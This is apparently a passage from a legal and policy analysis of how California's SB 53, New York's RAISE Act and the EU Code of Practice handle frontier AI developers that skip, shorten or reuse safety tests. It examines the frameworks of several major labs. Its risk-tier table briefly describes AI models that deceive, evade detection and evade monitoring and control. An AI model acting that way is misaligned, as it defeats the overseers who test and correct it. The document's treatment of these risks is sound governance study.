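| Registration | None | Large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years |
| New reporting duties | Generally need a new statute | The office can make rules |

In New York, "the office" is the new body in the Department of Financial Services. The words "in detail" in New York's requirement could matter for framework adherence, because a framework that promised only "appropriate evaluations" would be easier to challenge as incomplete there than in California. A large developer will probably write one framework for both states, so New York's wording may make the California document more specific. Either state's attorney general could then hold the developer to the extra detail.

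The larger difference is that section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets New York's office adopt rules to implement the Act. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, calls this rulemaking power broad and notes that California has no similar grant. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can make rules that recognise federal standards for incident reporting, and the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the Legislature, but neither power would let an agency demand a list of skipped tests.

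New York's office could probably adopt a rule requiring each large developer to list the tests it had planned, the number of runs it completed and its reasons for any gap. The Act allows the office to adopt rules, and the next sentence says it may "consider" such requirements. A developer might argue that the office may only consider them, not impose them, but that reading would make the clause almost useless, since an agency needs no permission to think about a rule. The Act's examples concern information about incidents, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. But the Act introduces them with "including but not limited to", so a rule about test coverage need not resemble them closely.

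The office might also be able to require testing records through the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". But the statement's listed contents are the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact people, so a rule under section 1429 would be a more natural place for that requirement.

### Stronger duties that lawmakers dropped

Earlier versions of both laws would have made skipped tests easier to find, and New York's was the stricter. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to record the specific tests and results it used in any assessment of a frontier model, in enough detail for a third party to replicate the testing. The developer had to keep these records until five years after it stopped deploying the model. It also had to write its safety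 protocol, the forerunner of today's framework, precisely enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had complied.

The March bill also included an annual audit. An independent auditor with access to unredacted material would have listed any instances of non-compliance, and the developer would have had to publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions. The auditor would have compared the checkable promises in the protocol with the records of which tests the developer used, which could have exposed many omissions.

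By June, only the duty to keep test records remained. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, the version that both houses passed on 12 June had no audit requirement and no longer required a protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. That text, also published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), slightly narrowed the record-keeping duty to cover only assessments required by the Act or the developer's own protocol. Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The signed text required no audits, although Cooley describes them as part of the original Act. The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole article, including the test-record clause.

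The test-record clause covered only tests "used in any assessment", so the developer would have had to record the 100 hacking runs in the ten-test case but not an uplift study that never began. The developer had to keep the records but did not have to publish them. The attorney general had an express right to see an almost unredacted copy of the safety protocol, but no such right to see the test records. An investigator who obtained the records could still have checked how many attempts the model had, which tools it used and which version the developer tested, and could have repeated the test to see whether the result was the same.

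The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added audits to the state's bill in July 2025. According to the committee's *SB 53*, auditors would have checked each year, starting in 2030, whether developers were complying with their own safety protocols. The committee's September analysis shows that the audits had been removed by then, along with other provisions, "to address opposition concerns". An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess models before deployment, keep the results and hire outside auditors.

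Supporters argued that developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own compliance. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes California's expert working group on frontier AI, which called independent risk assessment essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare. The duties would have applied to few companies, which weakened the objection about cost. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the original New York bill, cited a forecast of about a dozen companies by 2029.

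The committee chose the 2030 start date because there were too few AI auditors. This was a reasonable concern, since a weak audit could give the public false confidence in a developer's testing. But the delay would have left four years of releases without a required audit, and a model can be out of date within months.

Other objections concerned confidentiality and paperwork. In their letter, the business groups quoted the same working group's warning that developers should take care when disclosing details of specific vulnerabilities. A full record of a biological weapons test might contain such details. This is a good argument against publishing the record, but a much weaker one against requiring the developer to keep it privately. The groups also complained that a $1 million penalty for a possible paperwork error was excessive, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. That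 complaint would have been a strong objection to a rule requiring developers to record every test in detail, because even a careful team will sometimes lose a log file.

Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the prescriptive technical mandates of SB 1047. It also argued that without a legal duty, competition could give developers a growing incentive to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. But competition could just as easily lead a developer to shorten its tests while still publishing summaries, and an audit would have been more likely to detect that.

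In New York, the main pressure was to match California's law. MultiState reported that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. Her negotiations with Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, produced a compromise that adopted much of California's text and kept some of New York's provisions, but dropped the test-record clause.

### What the deletions prove

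A developer could argue that both legislatures considered stronger duties and removed them, so a court shouldn't restore them through interpretation. This argument is convincing for audits, because neither law requires one and California's committee recorded the deletion and the reason for it.

The argument from the deleted provisions is less convincing for skipped tests, because neither provision required developers to report them. The test-record clause covered tests that took place, and the audits covered compliance with the law or with the developer's own protocol. Lawmakers who rejected those duties did not necessarily reject a duty to disclose omissions. The deletions also don't create such a duty, so whether one exists still depends on words such as "conducted" and "misleading" in the current texts.

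The version of New York's statute that Hochul signed in December 2025 banned "false or materially misleading statements or omissions". The amended version's ban on false statements no longer mentions omissions, but this does not necessarily mean that leaving out a test is always lawful. A statement can mislead because of what it leaves out, whether or not the law mentions omissions. Lawmakers also may never have made a separate decision about that word, because New York replaced the whole article with text based on California's.

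In other respects the new ban is stricter. The old one applied only to developers who acted "knowingly", and only to statements or omissions in or about documents that the Act required. The new ban covers any statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and it exempts honest mistakes only if they were reasonable. A developer that carelessly and wrongly announced that it had finished all its tests would probably have escaped the old ban but could breach the new one.

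If New York's office tried to bring back the test-record duty through a rule, developers would argue that an agency can't restore what the legislature repealed. The office could answer that the bill that repealed the clause also gave it power over additional reporting requirements, which the original Act didn't, so lawmakers may have meant to leave the details to the office. This answer seems fairly strong, though it would be stronger if the Act included testing among its examples.

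### The ten-test case under state law

Both laws will apply when the developer in the ten-test case releases its model in March 2027. If the developer ran the seven finished tests under its framework, its transparency report must summarise the assessments they contributed to. The report could group the tests under biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and give one conclusion for each, so readers might never learn how many tests there were.

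The hacking test stopped after 100 of its 400 planned runs. It should be part of the cyberattack summary, but neither state requires the developer to give the number of runs. The developer could truthfully, and probably lawfully, write "We observed no successful attacks." Writing "We completed our planned cyber evaluations" would be false, and the good-faith exception would be unlikely to protect the developer, because its own team stopped the test. The AI Office would see the figure of 100 in the Model Report, but readers in California and New York might not see any figure.

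**The uplift study** never started, so there is no assessment to summarise. If the developer promised in its framework to run an uplift study before every release, it breaks both laws by deploying the model without one, even if its report contains no false statement. The attorney general would still have to discover the breach. If the developer promised only "appropriate evaluations", it has probably done nothing unlawful by dropping the study and leaving it out of the report. New York requires a detailed framework, which makes a promise to run the study a little more likely there.

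**The outside test** is the only one of the three that the developer must address in its report. Because no third-party evaluator had access to the model, the developer must publicly disclose that none took part. State law doesn't require it to say that it had planned an outside test or why it dropped the plan. The Code does require a justification, but only the AI Office is sure to see it. The developer would also have to be careful with a general claim such as "independent experts test our models", which might be true of its earlier models but misleading about this one.

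Gaps in the ten-test plan, such as the lack of any chemical weapons test, would also be easier to spot under the Code than under state law. Neither state lists risks that every developer must assess for every model. A report with no section on chemical weapons is therefore incomplete only if the developer conducted such an assessment under its framework and left it out. If the developer committed to an assessment in its framework and never conducted it, it has breached the framework, but its report may still contain everything the law requires.

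If the developer's staff used the model extensively before its release, the developer would have to send California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's office summaries of any assessment of the risks from that use, so both offices might learn slightly more. The summaries could well include the finished loss-of-control tests, and an official might ask whether anyone outside the company had checked the results. New York's office could also require developers to publish lists of their planned and completed tests for future releases. Californians could read those lists too, because developers publish the reports online.

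## When an updated model needs new tests and a new report

Developers usually change a model after releasing it. They may train it further, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power on each answer. Any of these changes can make old test results unreliable, but repeating every test could take weeks, so developers have a strong reason to rerun only a few and rely on the earlier version's results for the rest.

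Extra computing power is easy to overlook because the model itself doesn't change. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 2% of independent attempts. A user who can make 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer raises its usage limits, a test based on single attempts will understate the risk, even though the published figure is still correct.

Reusing test results from an earlier version can be sensible. If an update only improves the model's Danish, a new biological weapons study would probably waste the experts' time. But if a report lists old and new results together without identifying the version each came from, readers will assume that the developer ran every test on the current model.

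### When a changed model is still the same model

Signatories to the EU Code write a Model Report before they place a model on the market, so it matters whether an update counts as a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, which gives it its general abilities. They count everything the developer does to the model after that, before or after release, as part of the same lifecycle and not as the creation of a new model.

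Product names therefore don't affect what counts as a new model. If a company sells version 5.1 in March and version 5.2 in June, and both come from one pre-training run, the Commission treats them as one model. The AI Act defines placing on the market as the *first* time a model becomes available in the EU, so the developer probably has to write a Model Report from scratch only once per pre-training run. The Code's rules for updates determine what the developer must do for later versions.

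The broad view also burdens developers. Under the guidelines, they must keep their documentation up to date and keep assessing systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that this threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. If a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, another company would need to use more than 10^25 operations on its changes to become a provider, while the original developer could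 use twice that and the result would still count as the same model.

An update can also bring a model under the systemic-risk rules for the first time. Under the guidelines, developers whose models start below 10^25 operations should keep tracking the total throughout the model's lifecycle. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will.

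### What triggers an updated Model Report

Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the signatory had listed as ending the justification has come about.
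- The model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) have changed or will change materially. The Code mentions further training, additional tools and more computing power at run time.
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
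- Other developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, such as a much better method of testing.

The last example can apply to a model that hasn't changed. A developer that relied on a weak hacking test in March may have to update its report in May because researchers have published a stronger test.

The word "materially" leaves a lot to the developer's judgement, and small changes can add up. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks at release, and five monthly updates each add three percentage points. The developer might reasonably call each update immaterial, yet the model now solves 35%. A developer that compared each version only with last month's could miss this change. The question under Measure 7.6 is whether the original justification still holds, so the right comparison is with the version that the justification described.

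The deadline for updating the report depends on what triggered the update. After an incident, for example, the signatory has a "reasonable amount of time". If the signatory deliberately changes the model and plans to release the changed version, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before the release. This is the Code's strongest rule about updates, but it applies only if the change is big enough to require an updated report. The signatory therefore has to judge how much the model has changed before it does the assessment that would measure this properly.

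The AI Office may see the report slightly later than the public sees the new version. Signatories must give the office access within five business days of approving an update, and they can use the same 15-day extension as for a first report.

Measure 7.6 also requires signatories to give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each model that is among their most capable on the market. A signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk identified. The first exception doesn't include the word "materially", so on a literal reading, even a minor new tool would rule it out. The six-month schedule should therefore catch the slow drift in the hacking example.

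Each updated report must include a changelog that describes how and why the developer revised the report, with a version number and a date. The changelog helps an official find new results, but it is less useful for finding old ones because it might not mention results carried over unchanged from the previous report, such as a biology score.

### How the Code lets developers reuse results

In a full assessment under Measure 1.2, the signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one (partly by testing), and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. But the signatory doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate", so a full assessment can include very few new tests.

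The Code doesn't explain when an old result is still appropriate. Appendix 3 helps somewhat, because it requires testers to give the model the tools it will have in normal use. An old hacking result is therefore hard to defend if the model has since gained the ability to run its own programs. An old biology result is easier to defend if the new training had nothing to do with science and the old score was far below the risk tier. Even then, at least a quick check is worth running, because further training can unintentionally change other abilities.

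No clause in the Code requires developers to label results carried over from an earlier version. But the Model Report describes each evaluation and compares scores across versions, and a developer could hardly do either honestly without saying which version it tested. The AI Office can also compare the new report with the previous one. If a test has the same score and the same five sample transcripts in both, the developer almost certainly didn't rerun it. New transcripts would be weaker evidence of a rerun, since the developer could have drawn five more from the old run.

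Between full assessments, signatories must run "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points they choose and justify in their frameworks. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of extra training, or the moment more users get access. If the results look worrying, signatories must test more deeply or carry out a full assessment.

If the results look fine, the signatory can leave the Model Report as it is and doesn't have to send the results to the AI Office, though they should be in the records that the office can request under Measure 10.1. A decision not to update a report may therefore rest on tests that the regulator hasn't seen and that didn't have to meet the Code's quality standard. This is reasonable for dozens of trivial changes, but riskier when a change affects what the model can do over many hours with tools, which a short benchmark may not measure.

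### Models that count as similarly safe or safer

The Code has a separate shortcut for a model that is no riskier than an already assessed "safe reference model". A developer can compare versions of the same model, so last month's version could serve as the reference for this month's.

The new version must meet three criteria for each risk where the developer uses the shortcut. First, the developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. Second, the model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

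The word "known" gives developers an incentive to skip expensive tests, because a developer doesn't know what a test it hasn't run would have found. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to cover missing information and measurement error. But a margin on a lightweight benchmark helps little if the benchmark doesn't measure the relevant ability.

Normally, a developer can use a model as a reference model only if it has fully assessed the model, judged its risks acceptable, and sent its Model Report to the AI Office. Models released before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without meeting these requirements if the developer knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. This exception probably matters less each year, since few new frontier models will score as low as those older ones.

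The Code is less clear on whether a developer can chain comparisons, treating version two as similarly safe to version one, version three as similarly safe to version two, and so on. If it could, the minor gains that the Code ignores at each step might add up to a large one. The better reading is that it can't, because Appendix 2 refers to parts of the full assessment that a similarly safe model was allowed to skip. Such a model hasn't completed the full assessment that a reference model needs, so the developer would have to compare every new version with the last one it fully assessed. A developer could argue that an assessment with permitted reductions is still complete, and the Code doesn't expressly rule this out.

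Similarly safe status removes four duties:

| Duty | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Testing by independent external evaluators under Appendix 3.5 | The model is similarly safe for the risk in question |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | The model is similarly safe for the same risk |
| An updated Model Report every six months | The model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
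| A published summary of the Model Report | The model is a similarly safe or safer model |

A signatory whose models all qualify doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework either. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped.

The justification for using the concept goes in the Model Report. But if a developer decides that a new version is similarly safe and therefore skips the six-monthly update, there may be no new report to put it in. The AI Office could ask for the reasoning as a key decision under Measure 10.1, but only if it knew about the new version.

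### How OpenAI words its update rule

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Its rules on updating Model Reports follow Measure 7.6 closely, but several differences in wording give OpenAI more leeway.

| Subject | Measure 7.6 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Provide an updated report | "Determine whether to update" the report |
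| Exception for unchanged models | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| Exception for an upcoming release | The signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release one in less than a month |
| Change in use or integration | A material change is enough | The example is a change that materially increases risk |
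| Deliberate change to a model | Finish the assessment and the report before release | Update the report "as appropriate" after an assessment, with no stated deadline |

OpenAI's promise to "determine whether to update" may be harmless, since Measure 7.6 has exceptions and any signatory has to decide every six months whether one applies. The added word "materially" is less likely to be harmless, because it changes the outcome in realistic cases. If OpenAI gave a model a new tool that left its underlying capabilities about the same, the model's affordances would have changed, so the Code would require an update within six months. Under its own wording, OpenAI could decide that no update was necessary.

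The Code requires lighter-touch tests throughout a model's lifecycle. OpenAI writes only that it "may from time to time" conduct them, for example when it releases an updated model.

This wording does not reduce OpenAI's obligations under the Code, which it has signed. The full framework it gives the AI Office may be stricter than the public summary. But an outsider who relied on the summary would expect fewer updates than Measure 7.6 requires, and OpenAI staff who followed the summary exactly could miss a required update.

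### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

Both state laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but neither defines the phrase. Instead, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the same description, but "in detail".

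Two developers could therefore make the same change and reach different answers about whether it requires new tests and a new report. One might count only updates that add at least 10% to the training compute. Another might count any update that moves a dangerous-capability score by more than a set amount, or any that comes with a new product name. All of these rules are easy to apply, but the compute rule would not cover the addition of a powerful new tool, and the product-name rule would make the timing of public safety reports depend on marketing decisions.

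It is uncertain whether a developer's own test determines if a model has been substantially modified. The developer could point out that the statutes refer to how *it* determines when its models have changed enough. The attorney general could answer that the statute creates the duty to publish, and that a framework only explains how the developer plans to meet it. The attorney general's reading seems better, because developers with revenue of $500 million or less also have to publish reports for substantially modified models but don't need a framework. "Substantially modified" must therefore have some meaning that doesn't depend on a framework.

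That meaning is unclear. Both statutes use a different phrase, "material modification", for changes to a framework that the developer must publish within 30 days. A court might infer that "substantially" sets a higher bar than "material", or treat the two as near-synonyms.

It is especially hard to say whether giving a model a new tool counts as modifying it. A developer could argue that connecting a model to a web browser doesn't modify the model, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) haven't changed. New York's definition of deployment includes making a model available for "combination with other software", which suggests that lawmakers saw the software as separate from the model. But New York also defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include a built-in tool. The Code avoids this argument by listing additional tools as an example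 of a change that can trigger an update.

An update can turn a model into a frontier model for the first time, because both states count later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but fine-tuning it with another 2 × 10^25 would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The developer would then presumably have to report on it as a new frontier model, without needing to decide whether the modification was substantial.

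New York's office could also settle much of the uncertainty by using its rulemaking power to define the phrase.

OpenAI's framework has no criteria for deciding when a modification is substantial. It equates Model Reports with California's transparency reports, so the company might argue that its rules for updating Model Reports also cover transparency reports. But OpenAI limits those rules to models subject to the EU AI Act, and they concern whether a risk justification still holds, which isn't quite what California law requires. The attorney general could reasonably call the framework incomplete on this point. The gap will matter less if OpenAI publishes a system card with every significant update. In the framework, OpenAI promises details of its assessments "when a model launches", which may or may not include an upgrade to an existing model.

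When Anthropic announced the Frontier Compliance Framework it published to meet SB 53, it also proposed a federal law under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", using California's phrase without defining it. Anthropic argued that standards should be flexible enough to adapt as best practice develops, which is probably the best argument for leaving the phrase undefined. A definition based on training compute might have seemed sensible in 2023 but missed much of what models can now do with tools and longer run times. However, leaving the phrase undefined also makes it harder for outsiders to show that a developer should have published a report.

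### Earlier arguments applied to a new threshold

Outsiders will struggle to find out how often developers carry over results, because developers do not have to label these results publicly. One reported example involves a change to the standard a model had to meet rather than to the model itself. Anthropic reworded CB-2, a capability threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and called the new wording a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a third-party analysis of the policy, Anthropic therefore applied the arguments from earlier system cards to the new wording without rerunning the analyses behind them.

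Whether this was reasonable depends on how much the threshold moved. If the new wording only clarified the old meaning, the earlier arguments should still hold and new analyses would add little. If it made the threshold easier to reach, a model that was safely below the old threshold might be above the new one. The same question arises with the Code's phrase "still appropriate", and in both cases the developer is the first to answer it.

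Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, also offers a partial solution. It introduced Risk Reports that quantify risk across all of the company's deployed models. These reports don't depend on whether any single update was large enough to need its own document. But the policy is voluntary, and a risk estimate for many models won't necessarily show which version each test result came from.

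### The ten-test case, three months later

In June 2027, the developer in the ten-test case releases an update. It has trained the model further and given it a tool for running programs on a remote computer. The safety team reruns three of the seven tests it finished in March, one each for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The biology and loss-of-control scores stay the same. The cyberattack benchmark score rises from 41% to 52%, which is still below the developer's risk tier.

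The developer now has three new results, four carried over from March, and a hacking test of the old version that stopped after 100 runs. It still hasn't run the uplift study or the outside test.

**Under the EU Code**, the developer almost certainly has to update its Model Report before the release. The Code lists further training and additional tools as examples of changes that can require an update, and a rise of 11 percentage points is hard to call immaterial. The developer must also complete a full assessment, though it can reuse March results that are still appropriate. The biology results might qualify, but the cyberattack and loss-of-control results probably don't, because the model didn't have the new tool in those tests.

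The model's 100 failures on the hacking test in March are weak evidence about a version with more training and a better tool, and a developer that relied on them could miss an improvement in hacking ability. If the update raised the success rate to 5% per attempt, another 100 attempts would have more than a 99% chance of producing at least one success, so even the shortened test would be well worth repeating.

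The developer can't use the "similarly safe" shortcut to avoid outside testing. The higher cyberattack score rules out the shortcut for that risk. For the other risks, the March version is a poor reference model because a full assessment includes outside testing, which the developer skipped without qualifying for an exception. The developer therefore needs outside evaluators in June, and if it doesn't use them, it has to address their absence again.

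The AI Office could probably work out which results came from March by reading the test descriptions and comparing the two reports. If the developer wrongly decided that the update was immaterial and sent no report, the office should still receive one by September under the six-month rule. The report could come later if the developer has released a more capable model by then, since the updated model might no longer be among its best. The public might see only a high-level summary that doesn't distinguish the new results from the old.

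**In California and New York**, the outcome depends on whether the June version counts as substantially modified. If the developer's framework counts only large increases in training compute, the developer may decide that the June version doesn't qualify and publish nothing. The attorney general could challenge that decision, but would need to know roughly how much the model had changed. The rise from 41% to 52% might appear only in the report to the AI Office.

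If the developer publishes a new transparency report, it must summarise its assessments of the model and their results. Neither law requires it to say which version of the model each result came from. The developer could write that it had assessed the model for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and found it below every threshold, which would be true even though most of the results dated from March. Writing "our tests show that the updated model remains below every threshold" would be riskier, because the attorney general could argue that it misleads readers about what the developer tested in June.

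If the developer publishes nothing new, the March report will probably stay on its website, since neither law expressly requires the developer to withdraw or correct it. The report has to include the model's release date, so a careful reader who had heard about the June update could tell that the results predate the current version. Other readers would not realize that the developer had already replaced the model described in the report.

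## What developers' frameworks and model reports disclose

The state laws hold large developers to their own frameworks, so a developer breaks the law if it skips a test that its framework says it "will" run. It can skip the test with little legal risk if the framework says only that it "may" run it, or will run it "where appropriate".

### Firm promises and optional ones

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The company still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework, which partly overlaps with the new document. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. xAI (2025) dated its framework 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic had announced its framework on 19 December and was the first major developer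 to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

xAI made the most specific promises about tests. It named four public benchmarks for dangerous knowledge and skills, including Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. It also set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. On an internal test of biology and chemistry questions, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model lies under pressure, it must be dishonest less than half the time.

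This kind of condition in effect commits xAI to running the test, because xAI can't know that a model meets the limit without measuring it. If xAI deployed a model without running MASK, the attorney general would have a fairly simple case. But the limit is lenient. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives MASK scores for five models from four companies, and four scored 89% or higher. If those scores are the share of honest answers, as they seem to be, xAI would accept a model that lies more than four times as often as any of those four.

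OpenAI promised that every model covered by its framework will undergo "a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment. The tests measure whether a model may have reached a new risk tier, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that it has. But the framework doesn't name the tests or give the scores, so if OpenAI dropped a test, nobody could tell from the framework.

Before a new frontier model's first external release, Google DeepMind assesses it against the company's "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under an exception in a footnote, Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the "appropriate governance function" inside the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. This is sensible for a handful of testers, but they are only an example,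 and the footnote sets no limit on how many people a low-risk release can reach.

Google's promises about disclosure are weaker. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments, which "may include" test results. This passage does not cover a model that stays below every critical level, although the state laws and the Code still require Google to report on it.

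Meta made detailed promises about what it will report, but it has no "fixed set of evaluations". It chooses tests according to what a model can do and what the latest research recommends. For example, it would typically test for hacking risks once a model can write code to a certain standard. Meta has a good reason for this, since a fixed list would soon be out of date, but it leaves outsiders with no list to check a report against.

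Meta publishes its results in "preparedness reports," which it promises will describe how testers drew out the model's abilities, the time and resources they spent, and the access internal and external testers had. Meta refused to sign the Code, whose signatories give the AI Office much the same information in confidence.

Meta also promises to disclose "any known issues that could hinder generalizing our safety testing to real‑world risks". This seems closer to a promise to report omissions than anything in the OpenAI, Google or xAI frameworks. A hacking test that stopped after 100 of 400 runs is arguably such an issue. But Meta's example is a change in training that makes a model's reasoning harder to interpret, so the company could reply that it meant technical limitations, not missing tests.

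Bloomberg Government reported that Anthropic's framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited the company with a comparatively detailed safety framework that includes commitments to third-party audits. Anthropic is also giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, "employee-like access" to test the safety of its systems. Testers with that much access might learn which planned tests the company dropped, which testers who receive only a finished model could not know.

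| Developer | Firmest promise about testing | What stays optional |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Run a set of tests before deploying any covered model | Asking outside experts for input |
| Google DeepMind | Assess each new frontier model before its first external release | The assessment, if the release is low-risk; involving outsiders |
| Meta | Publish methods, time and resources spent, and testers' access | Which tests to run |
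| xAI | Keep each deployed model within two numerical limits | Publishing benchmark results |

Promises about outside testers are especially weak. OpenAI says it "may solicit" input from external experts, and that this "may include" independent evaluators. Google DeepMind writes that it "may engage" outsiders "where appropriate". Both companies have signed the Code, which normally requires outside testing, so they have less freedom than their frameworks suggest.

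None of the four frameworks would clearly have prevented the developer in the ten-test case from dropping the uplift study. Meta's evaluations "can involve" uplift studies, xAI's named tests are benchmarks, and OpenAI and Google leave the choice of method open. A developer that copied any of this wording could probably drop the study without breaching its framework. But a developer that copied Meta's wording would have to publish the time and resources it spent on its tests, which might well reveal that the hacking test had stopped early.

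### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four risks and defines tiers for three of them.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help equal to public resources, or technical help with known attack methods | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
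| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Helps people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Works at about the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

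These tiers describe abilities rather than test scores, so assigning a model to one takes judgement. OpenAI acknowledges this and treats the result of a single round of testing as the minimum a model can do, because better tools or prompts may bring out more. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This caution reduces the harm from a skipped test, provided that OpenAI treats the missing result as a reason for doubt.

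The tiers also leave a gap, because the upper two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats mainly cover biology and chemistry. OpenAI says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", and that anyone trying to build such a weapon would also need materials that are very hard to obtain. Similarly, xAI is reasonably confident that its models have not learned secret nuclear information, and it expects controls on nuclear materials to stop anyone from acting on what the models have learned.

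Both arguments are plausible, and it is useful that the companies make them public. However, both companies have signed the Code's safety chapter, which requires them to assess these risks for every model. An argument about uranium controls may justify a small test, but it is not evidence of what a new model knows.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as "Critical", a level from its Preparedness Framework. The description of that level closely resembles Tier 3 in the table, since both involve finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. But readers checking whether OpenAI had followed its Frontier Governance Framework would have to match the two levels themselves.

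### Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the fourth risk in OpenAI's framework and the only one without tiers. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through election interference or campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. It also writes that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release.

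There is a reasonable case for this. An influence campaign may involve thousands of posts from many accounts over several months, and each post may look harmless. A test based on single conversations would miss the pattern, but a company that monitors its users could spot it. Laboratory studies of persuasion may also be weak evidence of whether a campaign would change an election.

OpenAI's approach is still hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires it to evaluate each model for manipulation and justify accepting the risk before release, when it has no monitoring data on that model. OpenAI could use monitoring data from its earlier models, but those data would understate the risk if the new model were much more persuasive. The Code seems to require some manipulation test, though it leaves room for a crude one, since the science is young and "state-of-the-art" can't mean better than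 anything that exists.

The section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on tracked capabilities lists three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Manipulation isn't one of them, though OpenAI doesn't say that it runs no manipulation tests. It may run them elsewhere, and it may give the results to the AI Office in a Model Report that the public can't see. But OpenAI's public framework gives outsiders no reason to expect such a test before release.

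Google DeepMind also calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, in almost the same words. Unlike OpenAI, however, Google defines a critical level for manipulation, which is the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Google promises to assess new models for this and its other critical levels before their first external release. If it released a frontier model to the public without assessing manipulation, it would therefore depart from its own framework, while OpenAI could say that it had followed its own.

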